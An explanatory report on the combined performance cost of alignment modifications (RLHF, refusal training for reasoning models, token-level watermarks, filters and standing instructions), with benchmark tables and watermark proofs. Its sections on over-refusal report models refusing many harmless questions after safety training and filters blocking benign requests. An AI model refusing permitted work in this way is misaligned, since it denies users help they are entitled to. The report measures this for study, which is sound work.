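# The combined performance cost of many small alignment modifications to a language model

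## What is added to a language model, and what counts as a loss?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text, and it produces the answers in chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers rarely release a model straight after its first training. They train it further to follow instructions and decline dangerous requests. Some of them hide a statistical signal, called a watermark, in its wording so that someone with the right key can later show where a text came from. Developers also give the model standing instructions and use filters to block some user messages and some of the model's replies. Some of these additions serve alignment, which means getting an AI system to behave as people intend, while others help trace the origin of text or meet legal requirements.

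Any of these additions can make the product a little worse. The model may solve fewer problems, refuse harmless questions or take longer to answer. Researchers can measure the loss from one addition by testing the model with and without it. But a deployed product has many additions, and their combined loss need not equal the sum of the individual losses. A developer who knows every individual loss may therefore still not know the total or which additions cause it. In this report, a component is one addition, and the stack is all the components in the order the developer applies them.

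### From a prompt to a text

A model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT models used about 100,000 different tokens in 2022, according to *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism*, a talk the computer scientist Scott Aaronson gave while on leave to work at the company.

*Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) gives a definition that covers every model of this type. The model takes a prompt and the tokens x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁ it has already produced, and returns a probability distribution pᵢ over the next token. The same input always gives the same distribution. The surrounding software then draws a token xᵢ at random from pᵢ, appends it to the text and passes the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the software draws a special token that marks the end of the response.

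Some tokens are more predictable than others. Aaronson told Daniel Filan in a 2023 interview for the AXRP podcast that GPT gives "hill" a probability of more than 99% after "The ball rolls down the". In many other places, several continuations are about equally likely.

A setting called temperature changes the probabilities used in the draw. The software raises each probability to the power 1/T, where T is the temperature, and rescales the results so that they sum to one. For example, if three candidate tokens have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, these stay the same at T = 1 but become roughly 78%, 20% and 2% at T = 0.5, so the most likely token is chosen more often. At T = 0, the software always chooses the most likely token, which makes the text deterministic.

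At any temperature above zero, the same prompt can give a different text on each run, so no single answer shows how good a model is. Quality is instead measured as an average over many prompts and many samples, and a loss is a gap between two such averages. A gap of only a point or two may be due to chance.

### Where a component can act

Some components change the weights, the numbers inside the network that determine pᵢ. A pretrained or base model, which has been through only its first training, has only learned to predict text. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the network to imitate good answers written by people. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict which one they prefer. Further training then shifts the weights towards answers that the reward model scores highly.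 Jan Leike lists these steps in *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*. Every answer comes from the same weights, so training aimed at dangerous prompts can also change the probabilities on unrelated prompts.

Watermarks usually act later, when a token is chosen. Aaronson describes his own as a wrapper around the network. The simplest design raises the probability of certain secretly chosen word combinations, and Aaronson told Filan that one might worry that a stronger signal means worse text. His alternative leaves the probabilities pᵢ unchanged and replaces only the random numbers used to draw the token with pseudorandom ones, which are generated from a secret key and look random to anyone without it. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, his write-up of a talk to a 2025 workshop, he says the scheme changes "only how we use the probabilities". Mowshowitz adds in *This is fine* that the software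 was already using pseudorandom numbers, since true randomness is inconvenient to obtain.

The remaining components are part of the surrounding system and change neither the weights nor the sampling. Standing instructions are text that the developer places before the user's message, which changes pᵢ by changing the input. Filters are separate programs, often smaller models, that score a request or an answer and block it if the score is too high.

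Suppose a parent asks such a system how much paracetamol is too much for a small child. The question is harmless, though it resembles one that a poisoner might ask. An input filter scores it first. If the score is over the threshold, the system returns a stock refusal and stops. Otherwise, it puts the standing instructions before the question, perhaps a direction to keep medical answers short and recommend a doctor, and passes everything to the model. Safety training has raised the probability of an opening like "I'm sorry" on questions about overdoses, so the model may begin a refusal on one run and not on the next. The watermark's key determines which token each draw picks until the model produces the end marker. Finally, an output filter scores the finished response and either releases or withholds it.

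The parent sees only the final output. A refusal could have come from either filter, the safety training or the standing instructions, and the wording may be much the same in each case. The components also interact. If the input filter blocks the question, safety training can't spoil the answer, so the loss safety training causes on this question depends on whether there is a filter before it.

### Loss in symbols

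To make this exact, start with a baseline, which is the model without the components under study, and a quality measure Q, which is any stated test that gives the outputs a score: accuracy on a benchmark (a standard set of test questions), say, or ratings by users. Write Q(S) for the score when the developer has applied the set of components S in the stated order, and Q(∅) for the score of the baseline. Then:

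- The loss from a set S is L(S) = Q(∅) − Q(S). For the full stack N, L(N) is the total loss.
- The marginal loss of component i, given that the components in S are already there, is Q(S) − Q(S ∪ {i}).
- The interaction is the loss from components together minus the sum of their losses alone. For two components a and b it is L({a, b}) − L({a}) − L({b}).

A negative loss is a gain. In the invented example below, the score is the number of good answers to 100 harmless questions.

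| System | Score | Loss from baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 80 | 0 |
| Safety training only | 78 | 2 |
| Output filter only | 79 | 1 |
| Both | 75 | 5 |

Safety training alone lowers the score by 2 points and the filter alone lowers it by 1, which would suggest a loss of 3 for the pair. Together they lower it by 5, so the interaction is 2. This could happen if the safety-trained model names dangers to warn about them and the filter reacts to the names. The interaction can also be negative. If the one answer the filter spoils were also one of the two that safety training spoils, the pair would lower the score by 2 points and the interaction would be −1.

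The example also shows that the filter's marginal loss can't be specified without saying which model it is added to. The loss is 1 point on the bare baseline and 3 points on the safety-trained model. The total loss from both components is 5 points in either order (2 + 3 with safety training first, 1 + 4 with the filter first), but the order changes how much of that loss is attributed to each component.

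### A loss compared with what?

The choice of baseline can turn a loss into a gain. InstructGPT, OpenAI's early instruction-following version of GPT-3, shows a very large gain when compared with the pretrained model. Leike reports that people comparing answers to prompts from OpenAI's public testing page significantly preferred an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion weights to the 175-billion-weight base model, which is over 100 times larger, even when the base model's prompt included a few worked examples.

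Yet the same training lowered the model's scores on several standard benchmarks for question answering and translation. OpenAI removed most of this drop, but not all of it, by mixing some of the original training text back into the fine-tuning. So even with one baseline and one modification, whether the model got better or worse depended on how quality was measured.

The InstructGPT comparison also combines the effects of learning to be helpful and learning to decline, which a developer may want to measure separately. Leike notes that the preference figures leave out content restrictions and other safety measures, which might cause a loss of their own. Measuring that loss requires a different baseline, a model trained only to be helpful. If users rate the pretrained model at 30 out of 100, the helpful-only model at 75 and the helpful model with safety training at 72, the finished model shows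 a gain of 42 points over the pretrained model and a loss of 3 relative to the helpful-only model. Both figures are correct, but only the comparison with the helpful-only model helps a developer decide whether to keep the safety training.

Customers have yet another baseline, which is whatever the competition sells.

### The alignment tax and what it lumps together

These costs are usually called the alignment tax, or safety tax, meaning the extra cost of making an AI system aligned, relative to an unaligned one. *Pop culture alignment research and taxes* credits the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, and the spread of the term to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The EA Forum's reference list is consistent with that account. Its oldest entry is a 2017 page by Yudkowsky on the development time that alignment would add to a project to build artificial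 general intelligence. Later entries include a 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues on language assistants and a talk by Christiano, which appears to be the 2019 conference talk described in his post *AI alignment landscape*.

The term "alignment tax" has covered more than lost performance from the start. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax* also includes developer time and computing power. It describes a range from "no tax", where the aligned system loses no performance and nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned one, to "max tax", where the aligned system loses all performance. Leike splits the tax into performance, development and time to deployment. His rough guess was that developing InstructGPT cost 5–20% as much as developing GPT-3. He says that the alignment work took about nine months for GPT-3 and would later have taken about three, because the team could reuse data and code. Development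 costs and delays mostly occur once, but lost performance affects users with every answer, and it is where the effects of the separate modifications combine.

A language model's performance can get worse in several ways. It can lose capability, which means that it gets things wrong that it used to get right. It can also over-refuse, which means that it declines harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, even though it could answer them well. A benchmark made of algebra problems won't measure over-refusal, because algebra problems don't resemble harmful requests.

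Safety can also fall. *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models* (2025) presents evidence that a watermark can weaken the safety behaviour a model learned in earlier training, or make the model too cautious. A single score could hide this damage, because a model that refuses less often may look more helpful. Similarly, a model that refused everything would score well on a test of harmful requests. It seems better to keep the measures separate and give each its own baseline, total and interaction.

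The remaining losses are time and computation. Filters need computing power of their own, and an output filter that waits for the finished answer delays it. Leike proposes measuring lost performance in computation too. If the aligned model needs T% more computation per answer to get back to its old score, the tax is T%. Having the model always write two answers and keep the better one is a tax of 100%. (He puts four answers on a tenth of tasks at 40%, but counting only the three extra answers, as in the two-answer case, gives 30%.) This measure converts directly into money, but some losses can't be expressed in computation, because a filter that blocks a question will block it however many answers the model writes. Averages can also mislead. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* calculates that a hundredfold tax on one action in a thousand comes to only about 10% overall, but a user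 whose work consists of those actions faces the full hundredfold tax.

### Why developers care about the total

Aaronson told Filan that any safety measure is only as good as the willingness of an AI's creator to deploy it. Christ and colleagues treat that willingness as a design requirement. They think the maker of a leading model is unlikely to degrade it on purpose, and that at the current level of quality any noticeable change is liable to have bad side effects somewhere.

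Leike argues that if several companies have about equally capable pretrained models, customers who care about a skill will drift to the company whose alignment work has reduced that skill least. He thinks even a 10% loss might be prohibitive, particularly for businesses that reach a model through a programming interface and can switch suppliers easily. His example is DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, which launched with cautious restrictions that hindered some legitimate uses. Two competitors with fewer restrictions, Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, became more widely used. Leike calls this only a correlation, since the products differed in other ways.

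The history of watermarking suggests that the fear of a loss can be enough to stop a company from deploying a modification. By Aaronson's account, his scheme did not degrade the output at all, yet OpenAI declined to deploy it, in part because it worried that customers would dislike the idea and switch to a model without a watermark. But Aaronson's August 2026 post *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* reports that Anthropic now watermarks Claude's output, apparently to comply with EU regulations, and that OpenAI has suggested it will follow.

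These arguments mostly treat one safeguard at a time, but they matter most for the combined loss. Ten components that each reduce performance by 1% would reduce it by about 10% if their losses added up. Leike considers a loss of that size possibly prohibitive, though no single component would have caused much alarm. He does discuss accumulation, but across successive models rather than within one. He imagines AI systems doing the alignment work for their successors. If that work would normally cost 1% of a new system's development budget, even a tax of 1,000% would raise it only to 11%, which a developer could bear. But if each generation also has a heavier performance tax than the one before, he warns, the taxes compound.

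A reader's comment under Aaronson's 2026 post comes closer to describing the full set of modifications. The blogger John Gruber had objected to Claude's watermark because he thought only his own needs should shape text written for him. The commenter replied that every leading laboratory had long since added layers of modification to its models, from training data selection through RLHF to input and output screening, with a complicated mixture of good and bad effects on quality. That seems a fair answer to Gruber, but the same argument would also support adding any further component that looks small compared with the existing modifications.

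## What does each modification cost on its own?

Researchers have measured the effect of safety training more than that of any other component, and their results range from a 31-point loss on a set of reasoning tests to a small gain. Watermarks that alter token probabilities have reduced performance a lot on some tasks and almost not at all on others, mostly because some tasks leave the model more choice of words. Researchers have published few figures for filters.

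### Human feedback in 2022

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, measured how much performance GPT-3 lost when it was trained to become InstructGPT. They tested the 175-billion-parameter model on public benchmarks, with a few worked examples in each prompt, before RLHF, after RLHF, and after a variant of RLHF that mixed in some of the original training text.

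| Test | GPT-3 | After RLHF | After RLHF with original text mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2 (reading comprehension) | 69.75 | 51.95 | 69.93 |
| DROP (reading comprehension with counting and arithmetic) | 35.27 | 27.78 | 33.34 |
| French-to-English translation | 39.93 | 26.58 | 36.76 |
| HellaSwag (choosing how a scene continues) | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The first two scores measure how much an answer overlaps with a reference answer, and BLEU measures how much a translation overlaps with a reference translation. Plain RLHF lowered the SQuADv2 score by nearly 18 points and the BLEU score by a third. The mixed version adds training steps that raise the probability the model gives to ordinary text from its pretraining. These steps removed the loss on SQuADv2, turned the loss on HellaSwag into a gain, and left a loss of about 3 points on translation.

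Ouyang and colleagues also tried a simpler repair, which failed. RLHF normally includes a penalty that grows as the model's token probabilities move away from those of a reference model, so a stronger penalty ought to preserve more of the old abilities. They raised it to 100 times its usual strength on a 1.3-billion-weight model, but the lost scores never fully recovered, and the answers scored much lower on the reward model. Mixing in the original text seems to have been what mattered, although it doubled training time at the ratio they chose.

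The repair also looks worse without worked examples in the prompt. The DROP score fell from 27.53 to 13.08 under plain RLHF, and the mixing raised it only to 15.23. Supervised fine-tuning alone gave 15.79, so the human comparisons may have had little to do with this loss. The same supervised model scored 35.85 with worked examples, slightly above GPT-3, so it could evidently still do the task. Without them, perhaps it answered in full sentences, which overlap poorly with a reference answer like "25 to 44".

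OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions and not specifically to avoid harm, so it isn't quite a measurement of safety training. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic trained models of up to 52 billion weights to do both. They compared each model with its raw pretrained version on seven benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and text completion. Small models did worse after the training, a loss that Bai and colleagues call severe. The 13- and 52-billion-weight models improved on every benchmark except TriviaQA when the prompt contained no examples, and stayed level when it did. The training also improved programming ability in models that had first been trained further on code.

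Bai and colleagues concluded that alignment training has "essentially no cost to performance" in large models, and they warned against extrapolating from small ones. That seems right for the abilities they tested, but none of the seven benchmarks was built to measure over-refusal. Bai and colleagues also found a tension between helpfulness and harmlessness. Preference models (their term for reward models) trained mainly on helpfulness comparisons did far worse than chance at picking the less harmful answer, and the reverse held too.

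### Reasoning models

*Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) examined the same question in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. The researchers fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a model with 32 billion weights, on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals, going through the set five times. They tried two kinds of refusal. In the DirectRefusal set, every answer has the same short piece of reasoning followed by an immediate refusal. The SafeChain set has long reasoning before the refusal. They then tested the models on competition mathematics (AIME24 and the easier MATH500) and on GPQA, a set of doctoral-level multiple-choice science questions. To measure safety, they asked each model 1,000 new harmful questions and used an automatic judge to count the harmful answers.

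| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 16.67 | 40.40 | 65.20 | 40.76 | 16.7% |
| Reasoning model (s1.1-32B) | 40.00 | 58.59 | 91.60 | 63.40 | 60.4% |
| With DirectRefusal | 13.33 | 35.35 | 48.80 | 32.49 | 0.8% |
| With SafeChain | 30.00 | 51.52 | 87.40 | 56.31 | 30.8% |

DirectRefusal lowered the model's reasoning score by 30.9 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than it was before its reasoning training. SafeChain lowered the score by 7.1 points but removed only about half of the harmful answers. Some of these numbers are rough. AIME24 has only 30 questions, so SafeChain's 10-point loss there is three questions. The definition of harm used in judging was also broad. For example, one of the questions Huang and colleagues print asks for the f-word in Spanish. Neither the original model nor the SafeChain version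 refused to answer it, though the SafeChain version gave the wrong word.

They repeated the GPQA test on two other reasoning models built from the same base. DirectRefusal lowered each model's score by about 15 points. SafeChain lowered the score of one, a version of DeepSeek-R1, by only 1 point, perhaps because another DeepSeek-R1 model had written the SafeChain answers, so the training text resembled what the model would have written itself. SafeChain lowered the score of the other, LIMO, by 8 points without reducing harmful answers, which went from 29.5% to 30.5%. In a separate test, *RAJ-PGA* (2025) also found a large drop from DirectRefusal, which lowered a 32-billion-weight DeepSeek-R1 model's score on ARC, a set of school science questions, from over 95% to about 60%.

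Huang and colleagues write that there "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off", at least when safety training follows reasoning training as a separate stage. That is a strong conclusion to draw from DirectRefusal, a training set in which every question is harmful and every answer is a few words of thought and a refusal. Training on it for five epochs would probably teach a model to stop reasoning at length. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, treats the wider evidence as a reason to measure safety and usefulness together, not as proof that improving one must reduce the other. Short reasoning may not fully explain the loss either. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites work in which safety training with shorter reasoning gave the better trade-off.

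Other training sets have done much less damage, according to the papers that introduced them. *STAR-1* (2025) introduced a set of 1,000 safety examples and reported losses of 1.1% to 3.0% over five reasoning benchmarks, except for the largest model, with 32 billion weights, which gained 1.3%. *RealSafe-R1* (2025) reported that its models reasoned as well as the original DeepSeek-R1 models or slightly better.

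*SAVeR²* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) retested several of these methods side by side on small DeepSeek-R1 models, using five tests of mathematics, programming and general knowledge. STAR-1 lowered the average score by 2.5 points on the model with 1.5 billion weights, 4.0 points at 7 billion and 4.7 points at 14 billion. These losses are larger than the ones STAR-1's makers found, and they grow with model size instead of shrinking. Alpha-Align and TARS both use reinforcement learning. Alpha-Align lowered the average by 9.0 points at 14 billion weights, while TARS lowered it by 0.8 points at that size and raised it by 0.1 on the smallest model.

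Sun and colleagues were promoting their own method, so they had an interest in finding that rival methods reduced performance. Their method gained 1.5 points at the smallest model size, lost 0.7 at 7 billion weights and gained 0.5 at 14 billion. On the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion weights, it lost 1.3 points on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Differences this small are hard to interpret, since one AIME24 question moves the five-test average by two thirds of a point. They also define the safety tax as the fall in the reasoning score, counting any gain as zero, so noise can show up as a tax but never as a benefit.

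The choice of training data seems to explain much of the spread. *Beyond SFT* (2025) compared models fine-tuned on STAR-1, SafeChain and a third set, and found that the harm to reasoning depended on the quality of the data and the consistency of its answers. Large changes in behaviour don't necessarily reduce capability much. *Thomson* (2026) describes a "realignment" procedure that moved two models by roughly 75 points on the paper's own measure of the intended behaviour, while their average score on 18 capability benchmarks changed by no more than a point. However, the procedure lowered the rate at which the models refused unsafe requests by 0.8 percentage points.

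So a developer who uses a recent recipe might expect to lose between 0 and 5 points on tests like these, though some methods lose more. A crude recipe can lose far more, as the 31-point figure shows.

### Harmless questions that the model refuses

XSTest, a common test of over-refusal, contains harmless questions with alarming words, similar to "How do I kill a frozen program?" Sun and colleagues tested the 7-billion-weight model on XSTest and two similar sets. Before safety training, the model refused 4.7% of the harmless questions on average. It refused 35% after STAR-1 and about 65% after RealSafe-R1.

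Training on STAR-1 lowered the model's capability by 4 points and its willingness to answer by 30 points. A developer who tested only mathematics and programming would miss most of the loss. SafeChain reduced false refusals to 2% but improved safety only slightly. Its average safety score was 59, compared with 52 for the untrained model and 94 for STAR-1.

*RealSafe-R1* reports only a slight increase in refusals of safe prompts, which is hard to reconcile with the 61% that Sun and colleagues measured on XSTest alone. Model size may explain part of the difference, since larger models in the *RealSafe-R1* tests refused less often. The two teams may also have counted partial refusals differently.

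A model that often refuses harmless requests can still respond unsafely to harmful ones. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested the STAR-1 version of the same 7-billion-weight model on harmful requests placed in long texts. All of the model's responses were safe when it only had to retrieve a request that was stated outright, but 45% were unsafe when it had to infer the request from pieces scattered through the text.

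Some evidence suggests that over-refusal leaves the underlying knowledge in place. *The Alignment Veto* (2025) tested 26 models on culturally sensitive questions about 16 countries. Instruction-tuned models refused 23.9% of the sensitive questions and 12.4% of the benign ones, a gap of 11.5 points. Some models refused questions even when their internal probabilities for the possible answers matched the human data. Model size didn't predict the gap (correlation 0.17, not statistically significant), so over-refusal may not disappear with scale the way Bai and colleagues' benchmark losses did.

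The same study tracked the gap across successive training stages in two open model families, OLMo-3 and Tulu-3. The gap grew when the developers added training on preferred and rejected answers, and grew again when they added reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. These are marginal losses, since each stage starts from the model the previous one produced. The results also show that a stage meant to improve correctness can make a model refuse more.

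Companies report much lower rates of false refusal for commercial models in system cards, the safety reports that accompany a new model. According to *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a commentary on one of these reports, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 refused 0.23% of benign requests, against 0.05% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 0.13% for Claude Opus 4.1. The false refusals mostly concerned chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. Opus 4.5 also responded safely to 99.78% of requests that broke the rules. In Anthropic's *Claude 4.1 System Card*, the equivalent figure is 98.76% for Opus 4.1, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. Because these safe-response rates leave little room for improvement, the false refusal rate is more useful for comparing two models.

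The newer cards report mixed results on over-refusal. Anthropic places Claude Opus 5 among the recent models with the lowest over-refusal rates. Anthropic also reports that, in its programming tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 did, but also refuses more legitimate ones. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* states that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and makes fewer unnecessary refusals.

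Opus 4.5's 0.23% and STAR-1's 35% are not comparable, so the gap between them doesn't show that Anthropic has nearly solved the problem. XSTest consists of questions chosen to cause mistakes, while Anthropic uses its own set of benign requests. The baselines also differ. Sun and colleagues compared a model with and without one round of safety training, whereas a system card compares a new product with an older one that also had safety training, and everything else about the model may have changed in between. The difference of 0.18 percentage points between Opus 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 therefore can't be attributed to any one component.

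### Watermarks that change the probabilities

The best-known watermark of this kind is the red-green scheme, which Kirchenbauer and colleagues proposed in 2023. Ajith, Singh and Pruthi (2023), in *Performance Trade-offs of Watermarking Large Language Models*, describe how it works:

1. Before each draw, the software feeds the previous token and a secret key into a hash function, which turns them into a random-looking but repeatable result. The result splits the vocabulary into a green list, containing a fraction γ of all tokens, and a red list with the rest.
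2. The software adds a fixed number δ to the logit of every green token. A logit is the raw score that the network gives a token. To get probabilities, the software raises e to the power of each logit and rescales the results so that they sum to one.
3. It draws the next token from the new probabilities. That token then determines the next split.
4. To test a text later, someone with the key rebuilds the lists and counts the green tokens.

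Adding δ to a logit multiplies the token's weight by e^δ before the rescaling. Let G be the total probability of all green tokens before the change. A token with probability p then ends up with

- p·e^δ / (1 + G(e^δ − 1)) if it is green
- p / (1 + G(e^δ − 1)) if it is red

Suppose a model has written "Tomorrow will be" and gives "sunny" 60%, "mild" 30% and "foggy" 10%. With δ = 2, the weight of each green word is multiplied by about 7.4. If only "foggy" is green, the weights become 0.6, 0.3 and 0.74, which give probabilities of 37%, 18% and 45%, so the least likely word becomes the most likely. If only "sunny" is green, its probability rises to 92%. If all three words are the same colour, the probabilities don't change.

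The watermark has much less effect where the model is nearly certain of the next word. If the model gives "hill" a 99% probability after "The ball rolls down the", the watermark lowers that only to 93%, even when "hill" is red and every alternative is green. The watermark therefore mostly changes the text where several words would have fit.

For detection, let T be the number of tokens in a text and g the number of green ones. Text written without the key should have about γT green tokens, and the test measures how far the count exceeds that:

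z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

With γ = 0.1 and 100 tokens, chance would give an average of 10 green tokens, with a standard deviation of 3. A text with 27 green tokens has a z-score of about 5.7, which almost never happens by accident.

Ajith and colleagues applied the scheme to LLaMA 7B, a 7-billion-weight model from Meta. They kept γ at 0.1 and tested light, moderate and heavy settings, with δ at 1, 2 and 5. The moderate setting gave an average z-score of 5.61 on passages of 100 tokens, and about 20 tokens were enough to detect the mark with a false-alarm rate below 1%. The light setting needed about 100 tokens. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts real text less well, rose by 3% at the light setting, 7% at the moderate one and nearly fivefold at the heavy one. They expected developers to choose something like the moderate setting.

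The losses depended heavily on the kind of task:

- On summarisation and translation, scores fell by 15–20%. Some outputs contained factual errors, and some fell into repeating short strings of words, especially under the stronger watermarks.
- On questions with short answers, there was little or no loss, since the model was usually confident of the answer.
- On multiple-choice questions, where the model compares the likelihood of whole answers, its first choice almost always stayed the same.
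- On classification, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, accuracy fell by no more than about 5% on average over different keys.

The average for classification hides a serious failure that occurs with some keys. A classification prompt always ends with the same token, often a colon, so a given key splits the vocabulary in the same way for every question. If "positive" is green and "negative" is red, the watermark pushes the model towards answering "positive" for every review. With two labels and γ = 0.1, the chance that a random key makes one label green and the other red is 2 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%. At the moderate setting, such keys reduced accuracy on the film reviews to the level of guessing. If a company used a single key, its watermark would either barely affect this task or ruin it.

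Overlap scores like BLEU can miss changes in quality that a reader would notice. Singh and Zou (2023), in *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, had GPT-3.5 compare pairs of texts by Llama 2, one with a red-green watermark and one without. At a fairly strong setting (γ = 0.25, δ = 4), GPT-3.5 preferred the unwatermarked text in 67.4% of pairs and the watermarked text in 25.5%, and the rest were ties. It rated the watermarked texts lower mainly for coherence, depth and use of examples, and rated the two texts equally accurate in over half of the pairs. At δ = 2, it was much less able to distinguish them.

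A preference for one text doesn't show how much better it is, and language models are imperfect judges. Singh and Zou also got almost the same split, 67.5% to 25.3%, with a watermark designed to leave the text's distribution unchanged. Either that watermark did change the distribution in practice, or the judge was reacting to something other than altered probabilities.

Both studies used 2023 models with 7 billion weights. A stronger model might lose less performance because it is more often sure of the next word, but that would also leave fewer words that could carry the watermark. These results are better evidence of which tasks suffer than of how much performance a leading model would lose to a watermark today.

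### Filters and standing instructions

A filter lowers performance mainly by blocking harmless requests. Anthropic says the filters on Claude Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, will still block some benign or borderline requests. The company chose a wider safety margin because the model is more capable at cyberattacks. The filters produce fewer false alarms than those on Claude Fable 5 did at its launch, but they trigger more often than those on Claude Opus 5.

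A news item in The Executive Brief, *Claude Fable 5 blocks “Hello” in under 5% of sessions, Anthropic admits*, reports that, according to the company, Fable 5's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. Despite the headline, that figure includes triggers that caught something dangerous, so it is only an upper limit on false alarms. The item also reports that a blocked conversation passes to an Opus model. The user then loses the difference between the two models' answers, which may be small on an easy question.

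A filter's trigger rate also looks worse per session than per exchange. If a session has ten exchanges and each is equally likely to trigger the filter, a rate of 5% of sessions corresponds to about 0.5% of exchanges. A developer who compared one company's per-session rate with another's per-exchange rate could be wrong by a factor of ten.

The added computation is easier to estimate. A language model's computation per token grows roughly in proportion to its number of weights, so a filter with a twentieth of the main model's weights that reads every question and answer once would add about 5%. The developer adds this computation to every request, though nearly all of them are harmless.

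Standing instructions take very little compute, but they can change every answer. Anthropic found that safety instructions in the prompt on its website made Opus 5 handle harmful requests better than it did without that prompt. A developer would measure the performance loss by running the same comparison on harmless requests.

### The losses side by side

| Component | Baseline | Quality measure | Measured loss | Source |
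|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | SQuADv2 | 17.8 points | Ouyang and colleagues |
| RLHF with original text mixed in | GPT-3, 175 billion weights | SQuADv2 | gain of 0.2 points | Ouyang and colleagues |
| DirectRefusal training | s1.1-32B | Average of three reasoning tests | 30.9 points | Huang and colleagues |
| SafeChain training | s1.1-32B | Average of three reasoning tests | 7.1 points | Huang and colleagues |
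| STAR-1 training | DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-weight version | Average of five capability tests | 4.0 points | Sun and colleagues |
| STAR-1 training | DeepSeek-R1, 7-billion-weight version | Refusals of harmless questions | 30.3 points more | Sun and colleagues |
| Red-green watermark | LLaMA 7B | Summarisation and translation scores | 15–20% | Ajith and colleagues |
| Red-green watermark, δ = 4 | Llama 2, 7 billion weights | Preference of an AI judge | Unmarked text wins 67.4% to 25.5% | Singh and Zou |
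| Filters on Claude Fable 5 | None | Sessions with any trigger | Under 5%, including justified blocks | The Executive Brief |

Adding up the last column does not give the total performance loss from a stack of modifications. The units differ, and a point on SQuADv2 can't be converted into a refused question or a judge's preference. The models differ too, and Sun and colleagues found that the performance loss from a single recipe varies with model size. Several rows are also alternatives, since a developer would choose only one of the three safety training sets.

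Even if every study had used the same measure and the same model, adding up the performance losses would leave out interactions, because each study tested its modification on a model without the others. For example, after STAR-1 training, the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model refuses 30% of the harmless questions in XSTest, so a watermark can't lower the quality of its answers to those questions.

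## Can a watermark be proved to cause no loss?

Some watermarks can be proved to cause no loss. Ajith and colleagues could only test the models, prompts and keys they chose, but a proof about how the software draws tokens covers every prompt and every model, including a model that already has safety training and standing instructions. Such a proof requires a watermark that leaves the model's probabilities unchanged and replaces only the random numbers used to draw each token, as Aaronson's does.

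### Aaronson's rule

At each step the network gives the candidate tokens probabilities p₁, …, pₖ. Aaronson's software then computes a number rᵢ between 0 and 1 for every candidate i. It uses a pseudorandom function, which has a secret key and whose outputs look random to any efficient program that lacks the key. The input is a short run of tokens ending in the candidate. Aaronson told Filan that he used runs of five, so rᵢ depends on the candidate and the four tokens before it. The software picks the token with the largest value of

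rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

A less likely token has a larger exponent, so its rᵢ has to be closer to 1 before it can win.

Take again the model that has written "Tomorrow will be", and suppose the key produces these numbers:

| Token | p | r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.315 |
| mild | 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.582 |
| foggy | 0.1 | 0.90 | 0.349 |

The software chooses "mild", although "sunny" is twice as likely and "foggy" has the highest r. It would have chosen "foggy" only if that word's r had been above 0.947. If the preceding four tokens had been different, the three r values would be different too, and the software might choose another word.

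To someone who sees no pattern in the rᵢ, this rule looks exactly like an ordinary draw. *CertMark* (2026) includes a full proof, which treats the rᵢ as independent and uniform between 0 and 1:

1. Let Eᵢ = −ln rᵢ. The chance that Eᵢ exceeds s is the chance that rᵢ is below e^(−s), which is e^(−s). So Eᵢ follows the exponential distribution with rate 1.
2. Let Tᵢ = Eᵢ/pᵢ. The chance that Tᵢ exceeds s is e^(−pᵢs), so Tᵢ is exponential with rate pᵢ. One can think of Tᵢ as the time at which token i's alarm goes off, with likelier tokens tending to go off sooner.
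3. The logarithm of rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is −Tᵢ. The token with the largest rᵢ^(1/pᵢ) is therefore the one whose alarm goes off first.
4. Token i goes first at time s if its own alarm goes off at s and all the others go off later. The probability density for this is pᵢe^(−pᵢs) multiplied by e^(−pⱼs) for every other token j. The probabilities sum to 1, so the product is pᵢe^(−s). Integrating over all s from zero to infinity gives pᵢ.

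The rule therefore picks "sunny" 60% of the time, "mild" 30% and "foggy" 10%. *Multi-use LLM Watermarking and the False Detection Problem* (2025) proves that the rule always picks the same token as the Gumbel-max trick, an older sampling method that adds the random quantity −ln(−ln rᵢ) to ln pᵢ and picks the token with the largest total. For this reason, many papers call Aaronson's scheme the Gumbel watermark.

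### Finding the mark again

Someone who checks a text later usually doesn't have the prompt, so they can't recover the probabilities. But anyone with the key can recompute r for every token. Aaronson's score is the sum of ln(1/(1 − r)) over all the tokens, which is large if many r values are close to 1.

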